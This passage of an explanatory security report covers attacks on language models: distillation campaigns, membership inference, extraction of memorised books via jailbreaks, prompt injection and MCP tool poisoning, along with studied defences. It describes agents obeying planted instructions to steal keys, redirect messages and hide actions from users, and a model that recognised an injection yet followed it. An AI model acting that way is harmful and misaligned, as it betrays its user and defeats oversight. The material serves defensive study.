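| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

According to Anthropic, the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, found ways to collect other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resold access to American models. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers for training. Those customers may not have known that their data was going to another company.

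The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory (2026) that named six China-based companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. Five of the six were also on Anthropic's list. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

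Outsiders cannot easily check these accusations. Anthropic attributes the campaigns with high confidence, but its evidence is private account and network records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' advisory is also inconsistent about dates, because it says DeepSeek's copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Several companies and the government report the same practice, so large-scale copying very probably took place, but how much this copying contributed to the Chinese models is less certain.

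Distillation uses the same training method whether or not the teacher model's owner agrees, so whether it counts as an attack depends on permission and conduct. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as covert, unauthorised copying of a model's abilities on an industrial scale, usually aided by fraud such as fake accounts and stolen credit cards. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names to copy a model is clearly an attacker. A company that buys transcripts from a reseller is harder to classify, since it may never have dealt with the model's owner or agreed to any terms.

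The AI companies' own use of other people's work complicates their complaint about distillation. Alongside Anthropic's accusations, Fortune (2026) noted that the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. Both disputes were about permission, but the authors' case concerned copyright, while the distillation complaints rest largely on terms of service.

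Copying also creates a safety risk. According to Anthropic's own tests, a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and the original model's safeguards do not carry over.

A single request in such a campaign may look harmless, such as an instruction to analyse data carefully and explain the reasoning, so defenders look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic describes tens of thousands of similar prompts, spread over hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at one narrow ability. The NSA, CISA and FBI also point to new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and personal subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. Resellers make detection harder by mixing requests used for copying with those of ordinary customers, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

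Providers can respond by banning accounts, checking customers' identities and sharing evidence with each other. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training a student model than the full version. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, but a customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it. None of these measures reaches people who buy transcripts second-hand, and Martindale calls this route elusive.

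### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a model's training data included a particular record. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, an attacker who confirmed that someone's record was used would learn that the person had the disease.

Membership inference works because models memorise. Training lowers the loss on each example, partly by teaching the model general patterns and partly by fitting that example, so a model is often a little more confident about text it has seen. But a low loss alone is weak evidence that the text was in the training data, because some text is easy to predict anyway. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), Shokri and colleagues introduced both the attack and a way round this problem. The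 attacker trains substitute models on similar data, some with the record being tested and some without it, and compares how they behave.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the email assistant's model was trained on a certain email. Substitute models trained on the email have an average loss of 2.0 on it, and those trained without it average 2.3. Losses in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the real model's loss is 2.05, the attacker has some evidence that it was trained on the email, but far from proof, because that loss is only about twice as likely for a model trained on the email as for one trained without it.

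In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of attack on a much larger scale than anyone before. They trained more than 4,000 substitute models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random record from the training data a higher score than a random record from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size.

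Repeating training data made models more vulnerable. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through a full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, although the total amount of training was the same. Examples used late in training also tended to be more exposed.

Several earlier papers had reported an AUC of about 0.8 with attacks that train no substitutes and need much less computation. Hayes and colleagues, like other critics, object that those papers used text from after the model's training cutoff as the examples it had not seen, so an attack could score well just by recognising newer writing. In controlled tests, these simpler attacks often barely beat guessing. The best current evidence therefore suggests that membership inference on pre-trained language models is possible but weak, and that doing it well takes a lot of computation.

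The attacker needs the record in question, numerical scores from the model, and enough knowledge of its design and data to train good substitute models. The provider would probably not notice the attack, since it may send the real model only a few ordinary-looking queries. A developer is better off running the attack on its own model before release. It can also remove duplicates from the training data or use differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one example and adds noise, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

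### Getting training text back out

An attacker can also try to make a model reproduce its training data. The standard test takes 100 tokens of text known to be in the data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. The best runs recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied without a jailbreak. They needed 258 attempts to jailbreak Claude and 5,179 to jailbreak GPT-4.1, which then refused to continue after the first chapter.

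Those figures are close to a worst case. The researchers mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised heavily, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the results can't be used to rank the four companies. Still, the companies' safeguards did not always prevent a model from reproducing a book. The researchers told all four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the method still worked on some of the systems.

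The standard test for memorised text can miss cases because it requires an exact match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a model that had no chance of reproducing a passage exactly but an 86% chance of producing a version within five small edits. The risk was generally higher for larger models. A low score for membership inference does not rule out extraction either, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the success of membership inference and the recovery of training text.

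Courts disagree about what memorisation means for copyright. AI companies argue that training on books is fair use because the model turns them into something new. By January 2026, US judges had decided two such cases and found that training can be fair use, within limits, but both noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models reproduced substantial parts of their work. A German court, in a ruling under appeal, held that both a model's output and the memorised text inside the model can be illegal copies. Ahmed and colleagues don't try to answer the legal questions, but their results are the kind of evidence that the US plaintiffs lacked.

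An attacker can recover training text with only ordinary access to the model and, usually, the opening words of the text. Because this takes many queries, the provider is more likely to notice it than membership inference. Thousands of slightly different versions of one request, or a long series of requests to continue the same text, would stand out in an account's history. The provider can also block outputs that closely match protected works, but it has to check for near copies as well as exact ones.

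## Why do language models obey instructions hidden in what they read?

Prompt injection works because nothing inside a language model firmly separates the text it should obey from the text it should only read. An attacker may need only one email to inject instructions into an assistant, whereas extracting a model's training text can take thousands of queries.

### One sequence of tokens

Software joins the system prompt, the user's request and the emails into one sequence, and adds special tokens to mark where each part begins and what kind of source it came from. The model calculates the next token from everything in the sequence, adds that token to the end, and repeats. A sentence from a stranger's email goes through the same calculation as a sentence from the system prompt, and no step stops it from affecting the output.

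How much effect a hidden instruction has depends on the model's parameters, which are set by training. Developers train models to follow written instructions because this makes them useful. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models will also follow instructions from anyone else whose text reaches them. Further training can teach a model to give less weight to text marked as coming from outside, but this learned tendency can fail on wording unlike anything in the training examples.

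Ordinary computers have firmer protection because an operating system can block a program from opening a private file, however the program phrases its request. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares language-model applications to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, even those from strangers.

### From a translation trick to a remote attack

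According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 and called it command injection. The public learned of it that September, when data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was supposed to translate a passage but instead obeyed a sentence inside it. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain tricks, but GPT-3 still obeyed the sentence. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

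Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how well such simple attacks worked on 35 sample applications from OpenAI's website. They tried to make each application print a phrase of their choice (goal hijacking) or reveal its developer's instructions (prompt leaking). Their best attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time at goal hijacking and 23.6% at prompt leaking. The most capable GPT-3 model was the easiest to hijack, while the smallest was hijacked only 13.8% of the time, perhaps because it was worse at following instructions of any kind. However, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the full report on the Gray Swan competition, later found no significant link between a model's capability and its vulnerability.

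In those early experiments, the attacker typed the malicious text into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could instead put it where someone else's assistant would read it, and named this indirect prompt injection. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Instructions in a part of the page that the browser does not display changed the chatbot's behaviour. In one test, the chatbot tried to persuade the user to reveal their real name and to pass it on through a link. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it did not block the same kind of text in a web page.

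Greshake and colleagues also built a mock assistant that could read and send email. An injected message made it forward the attack to people in the user's address book, so the text could spread from one assistant to another like a computer worm. In another test, the assistant saved part of the attack in its long-term memory and was compromised again in a later session. These demonstrations used prepared content and don't show how often such attacks would succeed. An attack on a code-completion tool was much less effective when the researchers placed it inside a larger program.

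### An urgent email that the user never hears about

One of the competition's scenarios shows how little an attacker may need. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The inbox has a notice about an important deadline and a message that looks like marketing but contains the attacker's instructions.

| Step | Data | Authority | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker sends the marketing message | The attacker's text is in the inbox | The attacker can send mail to the user but cannot change anything in the inbox | None |
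| 2. The user asks about urgent email | The request joins the system prompt in the model's input | The user allows the assistant to read the mail and report on it | None |
| 3. The software fetches the mail | The deadline notice and the attacker's text enter the same sequence of tokens | The email tool runs with the user's permissions | None yet, but the attacker's text can now affect the output |
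| 4. The model's output tells the email tool to mark the notice as read | The software passes this command to the tool | The tool uses the user's permissions for something the user never requested | The notice no longer stands out as unread |
| 5. The model writes its summary | The summary describes other messages and omits the notice | The user relies on the summary as the assistant's own work | The user may miss the deadline |

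The attacker never breaks into the account, and the email tool works as its programmers intended. Marking a message as read is normal for an email assistant, so a monitor that looks for strange actions might well miss it. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's ordinary work.

The scenario makes the attacker's job easier in one respect, because participants could see the conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which command to trigger. A real attacker would first have to find out which tools the assistant had and how to identify the right email. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates, which ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models, as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn.

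### How the attack stays hidden

If the assistant had marked the notice as read but mentioned it in the summary, the user could have fixed the problem in seconds. For this reason, an attack in the competition usually had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply on whether it concealed the attack. In some scenarios, the reply also had to give the user a false explanation.

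A model can hide an attack without a motive of its own, because it writes its summary from the same sequence of tokens that contains the attacker's text. The attacker can therefore influence the summary as well as the action. Asking the assistant whether anything odd had happened would help the user little, because the injected text is still in the conversation and can affect that answer too. Greshake and colleagues found that in most cases the model kept following an injection for the rest of the session.

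Many products let users inspect the agent's tool calls, which in the email example would include the command to mark the notice as read. Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complicated for people to check effectively, so an attack stays hidden in practice if the final reply gives no clue. However, attackers often fail to keep clues out of the reply. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the judges' criteria for concealment only about a quarter of the time.

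### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name because the attack resembles SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its program builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and might delete the customer records.

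Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the name and supplies the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a name, never as part of the command.

In 2022, Willison hoped that language models might one day accept instructions and data as separate parameters. One of OpenAI's models already had separate fields for them, but text in the data field could still hijack it. Within days of naming the attack, Willison admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) to having no reliable way to beat it. By April 2023, Willison considered the parameterised approach extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were then designed.

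David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be completely fixed. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train the model to favour instructions over data, or mark which text is data, but the model still has no built-in distinction between the two. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as they can prevent SQL injection.

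SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks to produce safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their applications before designing for prompt injection.

Assistants also differ from databases in that they often have to act on what they read, whereas a database never has a reason to treat a customer's name as a command. If Anna writes to ask for Thursday's agenda, the user may want the assistant to send it. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a web page with instructions on where to click for a sports score, which a browsing assistant should follow if the user wants the score. Even if all outside text were perfectly labelled, the assistant would still have to decide which requests in it to act on.

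### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an older term from computer security for a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. In the email example, the sender of the marketing message cannot mark the user's mail as read, but the assistant can, and the attack gets the assistant to do it.

Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who it is acting for. That is hard to do with a language model, because the assistant sends every command to the email tool in the user's name. The command to mark a message as read looks the same whether the user's request or the attacker's text produced it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can use. One simple rule, from a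 discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" identifies the combination of abilities that lets an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control;
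- a way to send information out.

The email assistant has all three, since it can read the inbox, receive messages from strangers, and send mail. Removing the email-sending tool might not be enough, because an agent can also leak data by loading an image from the attacker's website or by showing the user a link that contains the stolen information. Willison warns that people can easily assemble the trifecta by connecting tools from different makers through MCP. No single maker can make the combination safe because none of them controls all of it.

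The trifecta describes the conditions for theft, but other kinds of harm need fewer of its three properties. The deadline attack, for example, sends nothing to the attacker, so it would still work on an assistant that could not send information out. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who researches AI security at the company Pillar Security, made a similar point at a conference in June 2026. Fogel also described a rule from Meta that an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in any session that runs without human approval. Fogel thinks the trifecta and Meta's rule both help to limit damage, but neither is a complete defence because researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties.

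### Training an order of priority

If training decides which instructions a model obeys, better training should make the model harder to hijack. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed teaching models an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's current version puts the system message first, then the application's developer, then the user, and finally tool results, including web pages and emails. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it not to give away answers. When a student asks for just the answer, a model that follows the hierarchy helps with the first step instead.

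Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a formula:

*Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁*

The model starts with *B₀*, the set of all possible responses, and narrows it one source at a time. *Cᵢ* is the set of responses that would satisfy source *i*, with sources numbered from most to least trusted, and ∩ means the responses that two sets share. If no remaining response would satisfy a source, the model ignores that source's instructions.

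In the email example, the user wants to know about urgent mail and the attacker wants the assistant to leave out an urgent notice. No response can satisfy both, so the rule discards the attacker's instructions. But if the attacker only asked the assistant to mark the notice as read, this would not conflict with anything the user had said, and the rule, taken literally, would allow it.

Wallace and colleagues avoided this gap by training their model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. They trained another model to write injections and insert them into search results, then trained the main model to give the answer it would have given without the injected text. This training also teaches a model to ignore harmless requests, such as Anna's request for the agenda. They listed a more flexible treatment as future work.

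"The Instruction Hierarchy" treats instructions from users differently from those hidden in what a model reads, since a model that ignored its users would be useless. To make training examples, it splits requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and places them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to combine compatible instructions into one response, but it also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks.

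Guo and colleagues made the training harder to cheat. A second model writes a message meant to make the model being trained break a higher-priority rule, tests it, and revises it using the results. The rules are simple, such as not revealing a PIN, so a short program can check whether the trained model obeyed. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. After this training, a small OpenAI model resisted 88.2% of attacks by adaptive human red-teamers, up from 63.8%.

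The training depends on the software labelling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that forge the markers for a more trusted source inside a tool's output, and therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement. A user can also defeat the labels accidentally by pasting text from an attacker's web page into a request. The model then receives the attacker's words with the user's level of trust.

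The levels are also coarse. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no earlier published method trained a model on more than three or four levels. In OpenAI's order, an email from the user's manager has the same priority as an email from a stranger, because both arrive as tool results.

### Is the flaw inherent?

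Fogel considers prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem because a model processes all its input as one sequence and cannot reliably enforce boundaries between sources. OpenAI's results show that training can make attacks fail more often, which is compatible with Fogel's objection that nothing guarantees they will fail. According to Rijo, ranking gives a model a preference among its inputs but does not separate them.

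The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying. If each attack succeeded independently at the rates Guo and colleagues measured, ten attempts would have about a 99% chance of at least one success before the training and about 72% after it. Willison similarly criticises security products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate would be a failing grade in web security.

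There is strong evidence that the flaw is inherent in current language models. More than three years after Goodside's examples, every model in the competition still followed some injected instructions, including models that their companies had trained to resist such instructions. But nobody has proved that every future model must have the same weakness, and the critics don't claim this. Willison's doubts concerned the current architecture, and David C wrote only that a complete fix may never come.

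A different architecture might help. Wallace and colleagues suggested giving the model a separate internal representation for each level of trust, so that every token from an email could carry a mark that the email's wording could not forge. The model would still have to learn what to do with those marks and to judge which requests in an email it should carry out.

Until somebody builds a model that reliably separates instructions from data, developers can limit what a hijacked assistant can do. David C advises planning for the remaining risk and, where a system cannot tolerate it, considering not using a language model at all.

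## What is tool poisoning?

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for an AI model in a tool's description or other metadata. The model usually receives a description of every tool it can call before the user asks for anything, and each description comes from whoever made the tool. *MCP-ITP* (2026) classes tool poisoning as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. The attacker has to get the user to connect the tool, but the attack may work even if the model never calls it.

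### How MCP brings a tool to the model

Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Toolmakers offer their tools through programs called servers, and an application such as the email assistant can connect to several at once. A tool call then takes four steps:

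1. The application asks each server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts.
3. The application gives this information to the model along with the user's request.
4. When the model calls a tool, the application passes the call to that tool's server to run.

The user does not have to name a tool for the model to use it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and call them by itself.

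### Why a description can act as an instruction

Legitimate tool descriptions often contain instructions. A calendar tool's description might tell the model to check for clashes before it adds a meeting, and a good assistant should follow that instruction. If the calendar's maker adds an instruction to include the user's recent mail in every request, it appears in the same place and in the same kind of language as the legitimate one. Wallace and colleagues could train a model to ignore all instructions in web pages, but a model that ignored all instructions in tool descriptions would use its tools badly.

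The user seldom sees this text. Applications typically show users a simplified version of a tool's description and give the model the full one, according to Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which named tool poisoning.

### The calculator and WhatsApp demonstrations

Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, published its first demonstration of tool poisoning on 1 April 2025. Its researchers made a calculator tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read two private files, which held login details and a key for accessing other computers, and to pass their contents to the calculator as an extra input. Cursor, a popular coding agent, did this. The instructions also called for a long explanation of addition, which helped conceal the theft. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog did not show the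 full input, so the user could not see the key.

In a second test, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email tool as well as the malicious calculator. This time the calculator's description contained false rules for sending email. Cursor sent the user's messages to the attacker even when the user had specified another recipient.

Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) described an attack through a tool that supplies a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it, but the second time its server started, the server supplied a new one with instructions about a separate, trusted WhatsApp tool. When the user sent a message, the agent changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the user's chat history, without ever calling the fact tool. The approval dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a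 one-word greeting, with the stolen text out of sight to the right.

These demonstrations show that the attacks can work on a real product, but not how often they would succeed.

### Three forms, and the limits of approving a tool once

The demonstrations involve three forms of tool poisoning, which an attacker can combine. The email assistant's add-on calendar could carry out any of them.

| Form | What the calendar's maker does | What the user approved |
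|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the description | Adds an instruction to include recent mail in every calendar request | The poisoned calendar, probably after seeing a shortened description |
| Change after approval, or "rug pull" | Supplies an honest description at first and a poisoned one a month later | A description that the model no longer receives |
| Altering the use of another tool, or "shadowing" | Adds an instruction to send a copy of every email to the maker | The calendar and an honest email tool, each considered separately |

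A careful user could catch the first form by reading the full description before approving the tool.

Approving a tool once does not protect against later changes. The MCP specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. It recommends, but does not require, that servers notify applications of changes, and an application has to sign up for the notices. An attacker who controls the server can choose not to send one. Even if the application fetches the new description, it may not ask the user to approve the tool again. Invariant Labs found in 2025 that applications did not tell users about changed descriptions.

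Shadowing gets around user approval in a different way. The user judges the calendar tool by what a calendar can do, but its description can affect any other tool in the same conversation. The harmful action then goes through the email tool, which the user has good reason to trust. In April 2025, Willison connected this to the confused deputy problem, because the calendar's maker can use permissions that the user gave only to the email tool.

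### What MCPTox measured

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. The researchers took 353 genuine tools from 45 live MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases with help from language models, checking each by hand. They put a poisoned tool's description into a model's prompt alongside a server's genuine tools, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tools it tried to call.

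The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the malicious action. If the model called the poisoned tool, they counted a failure because the attack was less stealthy, although the attacker had still influenced the model. These cases made up 18.9% of failures. The researchers excluded invalid outputs from their calculations. Their success rate therefore measures what models tried to do, not how much data an attacker would have obtained.

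The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. The researchers tested 16 models, but the results list 20 agents because they tested four models both with and without reasoning, where a model works through a problem in writing before it acts. Attacks that changed an input to a genuine tool, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Such a change may be hard for a model to detect because the user did want the tool to be called. Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases.

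Testing a model against malicious emails or web pages may reveal little about its resistance to tool poisoning. When the MCPTox researchers moved attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions, the attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against one model, compared with 41.8% for attacks written as descriptions. The researchers suggest that a tool's result stands out because it is the newest text the model has received, whereas a description is one of many. Invariant Labs also had to adapt its WhatsApp attack to move the instructions from a tool description to an incoming message.

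### Are more capable models more susceptible?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their results for Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models allow a fairly direct comparison.

| Qwen3 model's parameters | Success rate without reasoning | Success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
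| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning more than doubled the attack success rate at every model size. The effect of size was much less regular. The 14-billion-parameter model was the least susceptible, and the largest model was less susceptible than the 32-billion-parameter one. A model may also have had a low rate because it was too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions, rather than because it recognised them as malicious.

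Tests on newer models do not support a general rule. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attack scenarios, most of them based on poisoned descriptions. They ran the models through 11 frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, and through OpenAI's plain interface. Unlike in MCPTox, the tools actually ran, and the researchers planted a secret for the agents to leak. The overall success rate was 22.9%, but it varied enormously between models:

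| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were much harder to fool than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model was about twice as easy to fool as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the difference most likely comes from how much each company has invested in training its models to resist attacks. Refusals had also become more common. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 trials, and only eight of the attacks on it succeeded. But in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and carried out its instructions anyway.

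The low rates may overstate how well the models resist attacks. The attacks were static and based on published techniques, so some models may have seen similar examples in training. The researchers also did not measure how well the models handled the same tasks without an attack, so a model that used its tools badly could look resistant. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 3.6% in this test but 70.9% in MCPTox. The researchers confirmed that the secret reached the attacker in only 255 of the 2,113 attacks counted as successful, partly because many attacks used dummy tools that sent nothing.

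Other tests from 2026 also had mixed results. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) changed only the model and kept the agent's software the same. In 15 trials per model, attacks that used a poisoned description to alter the inputs of a tool call succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7, 33% against a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters, 67% against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tested tools that web pages offer to agents, found that misleading descriptions generally worked less well on newer models, but attacks that exploited the way pages register their tools remained almost as effective as before.

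A company therefore cannot judge a model's resistance to tool poisoning from its general ability. The choice of model matters a great deal because, as Shaikh and Montaruli found, none of the 11 frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions. Eight of them had overall attack success rates between 23% and 26%, about the same as OpenAI's plain interface.

### Fixing, signing and scanning descriptions

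An application can guard against later changes to a tool by pinning it. When the user approves the tool, the application computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of its description and schema. It computes the hash again whenever it fetches the list of tools, and blocks the tool or asks the user if the hash has changed. This takes little computation, but it does not help if the description was malicious from the start, or if a remote server changes what the tool does without changing its description. Users may also become used to approving changes without reading them if honest toolmakers update their descriptions often.

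A toolmaker can also sign a description cryptographically, which lets the application check who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. This makes it harder to impersonate a trusted toolmaker, but attackers can sign their own tools, so a valid signature does not show that a description is safe.

Scanners look for suspicious text in a tool's description before it reaches the model. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple one that searched for unusual length, encoded text, and commands involving other tools or web addresses. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as recommending it for a different task. The scanner missed attacks whose instructions were phrased as company policy, written in another language, or placed outside the description.

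A language model can do the scanning instead, but it may not do much better against shadowing. Birhan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each tool's description when the tool was registered and each result before the agent's model received it. Across eight types of attack, many of which did not involve descriptions, this reduced the average success rate from 80.6% to 53.8%. For poisoned descriptions that altered the inputs of a tool call, the rate fell only from 55% to 50%, a difference of one attack in 20. The scanner did not recheck descriptions that changed later.

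Attackers can also adapt their wording to evade a scanner. Shaikh and Montaruli report that the automated method in *MCP-ITP* achieved a success rate of 84.2% while evading detection.

### Informing the user and limiting the damage

Invariant Labs recommended that applications show users the full description and distinguish text meant for people from text meant for the model. An application can also highlight what has changed since the user last approved a tool, and show every input before a call runs. Users can still miss an input that is shown, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, where the stolen text was in the dialog but the user had to scroll to find it. Descriptions can also contain invisible characters, which *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) identifies as a gap between what the user approves and what the model receives. In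 Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, though, attacks that relied on invisible characters never succeeded.

Isolating servers from one another is a more direct defence against shadowing. If the calendar's description never appears in the same conversation as the email tool, it cannot change how the model sends mail. But users connect several tools because they want to combine them, and an assistant that kept these two apart could not email Anna about a free slot in the calendar. Running the calendar's code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach, does not prevent shadowing. As Invariant Labs pointed out, the attack works through the text the model reads, and the calendar's code may be harmless.

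Tighter permissions limit the damage when other defences fail. A calculator does not need private files, so an application could block an agent from reading them while it is doing arithmetic. An email assistant must be able to send mail, so an attacker who changes the recipient is misusing a permission that the developer cannot remove. The developer could still restrict the assistant to known contacts or require approval for new addresses.

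### What the MCP specification leaves to others

The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any tool call and that applications show users the inputs before sending them to a server. The project's general guidance (Model Context Protocol) advises treating descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. The July 2026 revision tightened the rules for logging in to servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no requirement for applications to pin descriptions or for toolmakers to sign them.

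Toolmakers can already add annotations, which are labels stating, for instance, that a tool only reads data. In March 2026, the project's blog listed five open proposals for new labels or related features (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Some would help applications detect when a session has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The post also warned that labels from an untrusted server can be false, and that developers who need a guarantee should use network controls or sandboxing instead. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance published in May, called for clearer protocol specifications and more careful implementation.

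Software makers disagree with Shaikh and Montaruli about who should provide protection. The two researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that applications should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most widely used of the frameworks tested, said its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft answered that its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted.

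Microsoft's position makes some sense for a server that runs on the user's own computer. Anyone who installs a malicious one has already run the attacker's program, which might be able to steal files without fooling a model. The position is less convincing for a remote server, which may have no access to the user's files or mail until it uses a poisoned description to get the model to call tools that do. To trust such a server safely, the user has to vet its descriptions, which is impossible if the application does not show them in full or report when they change.

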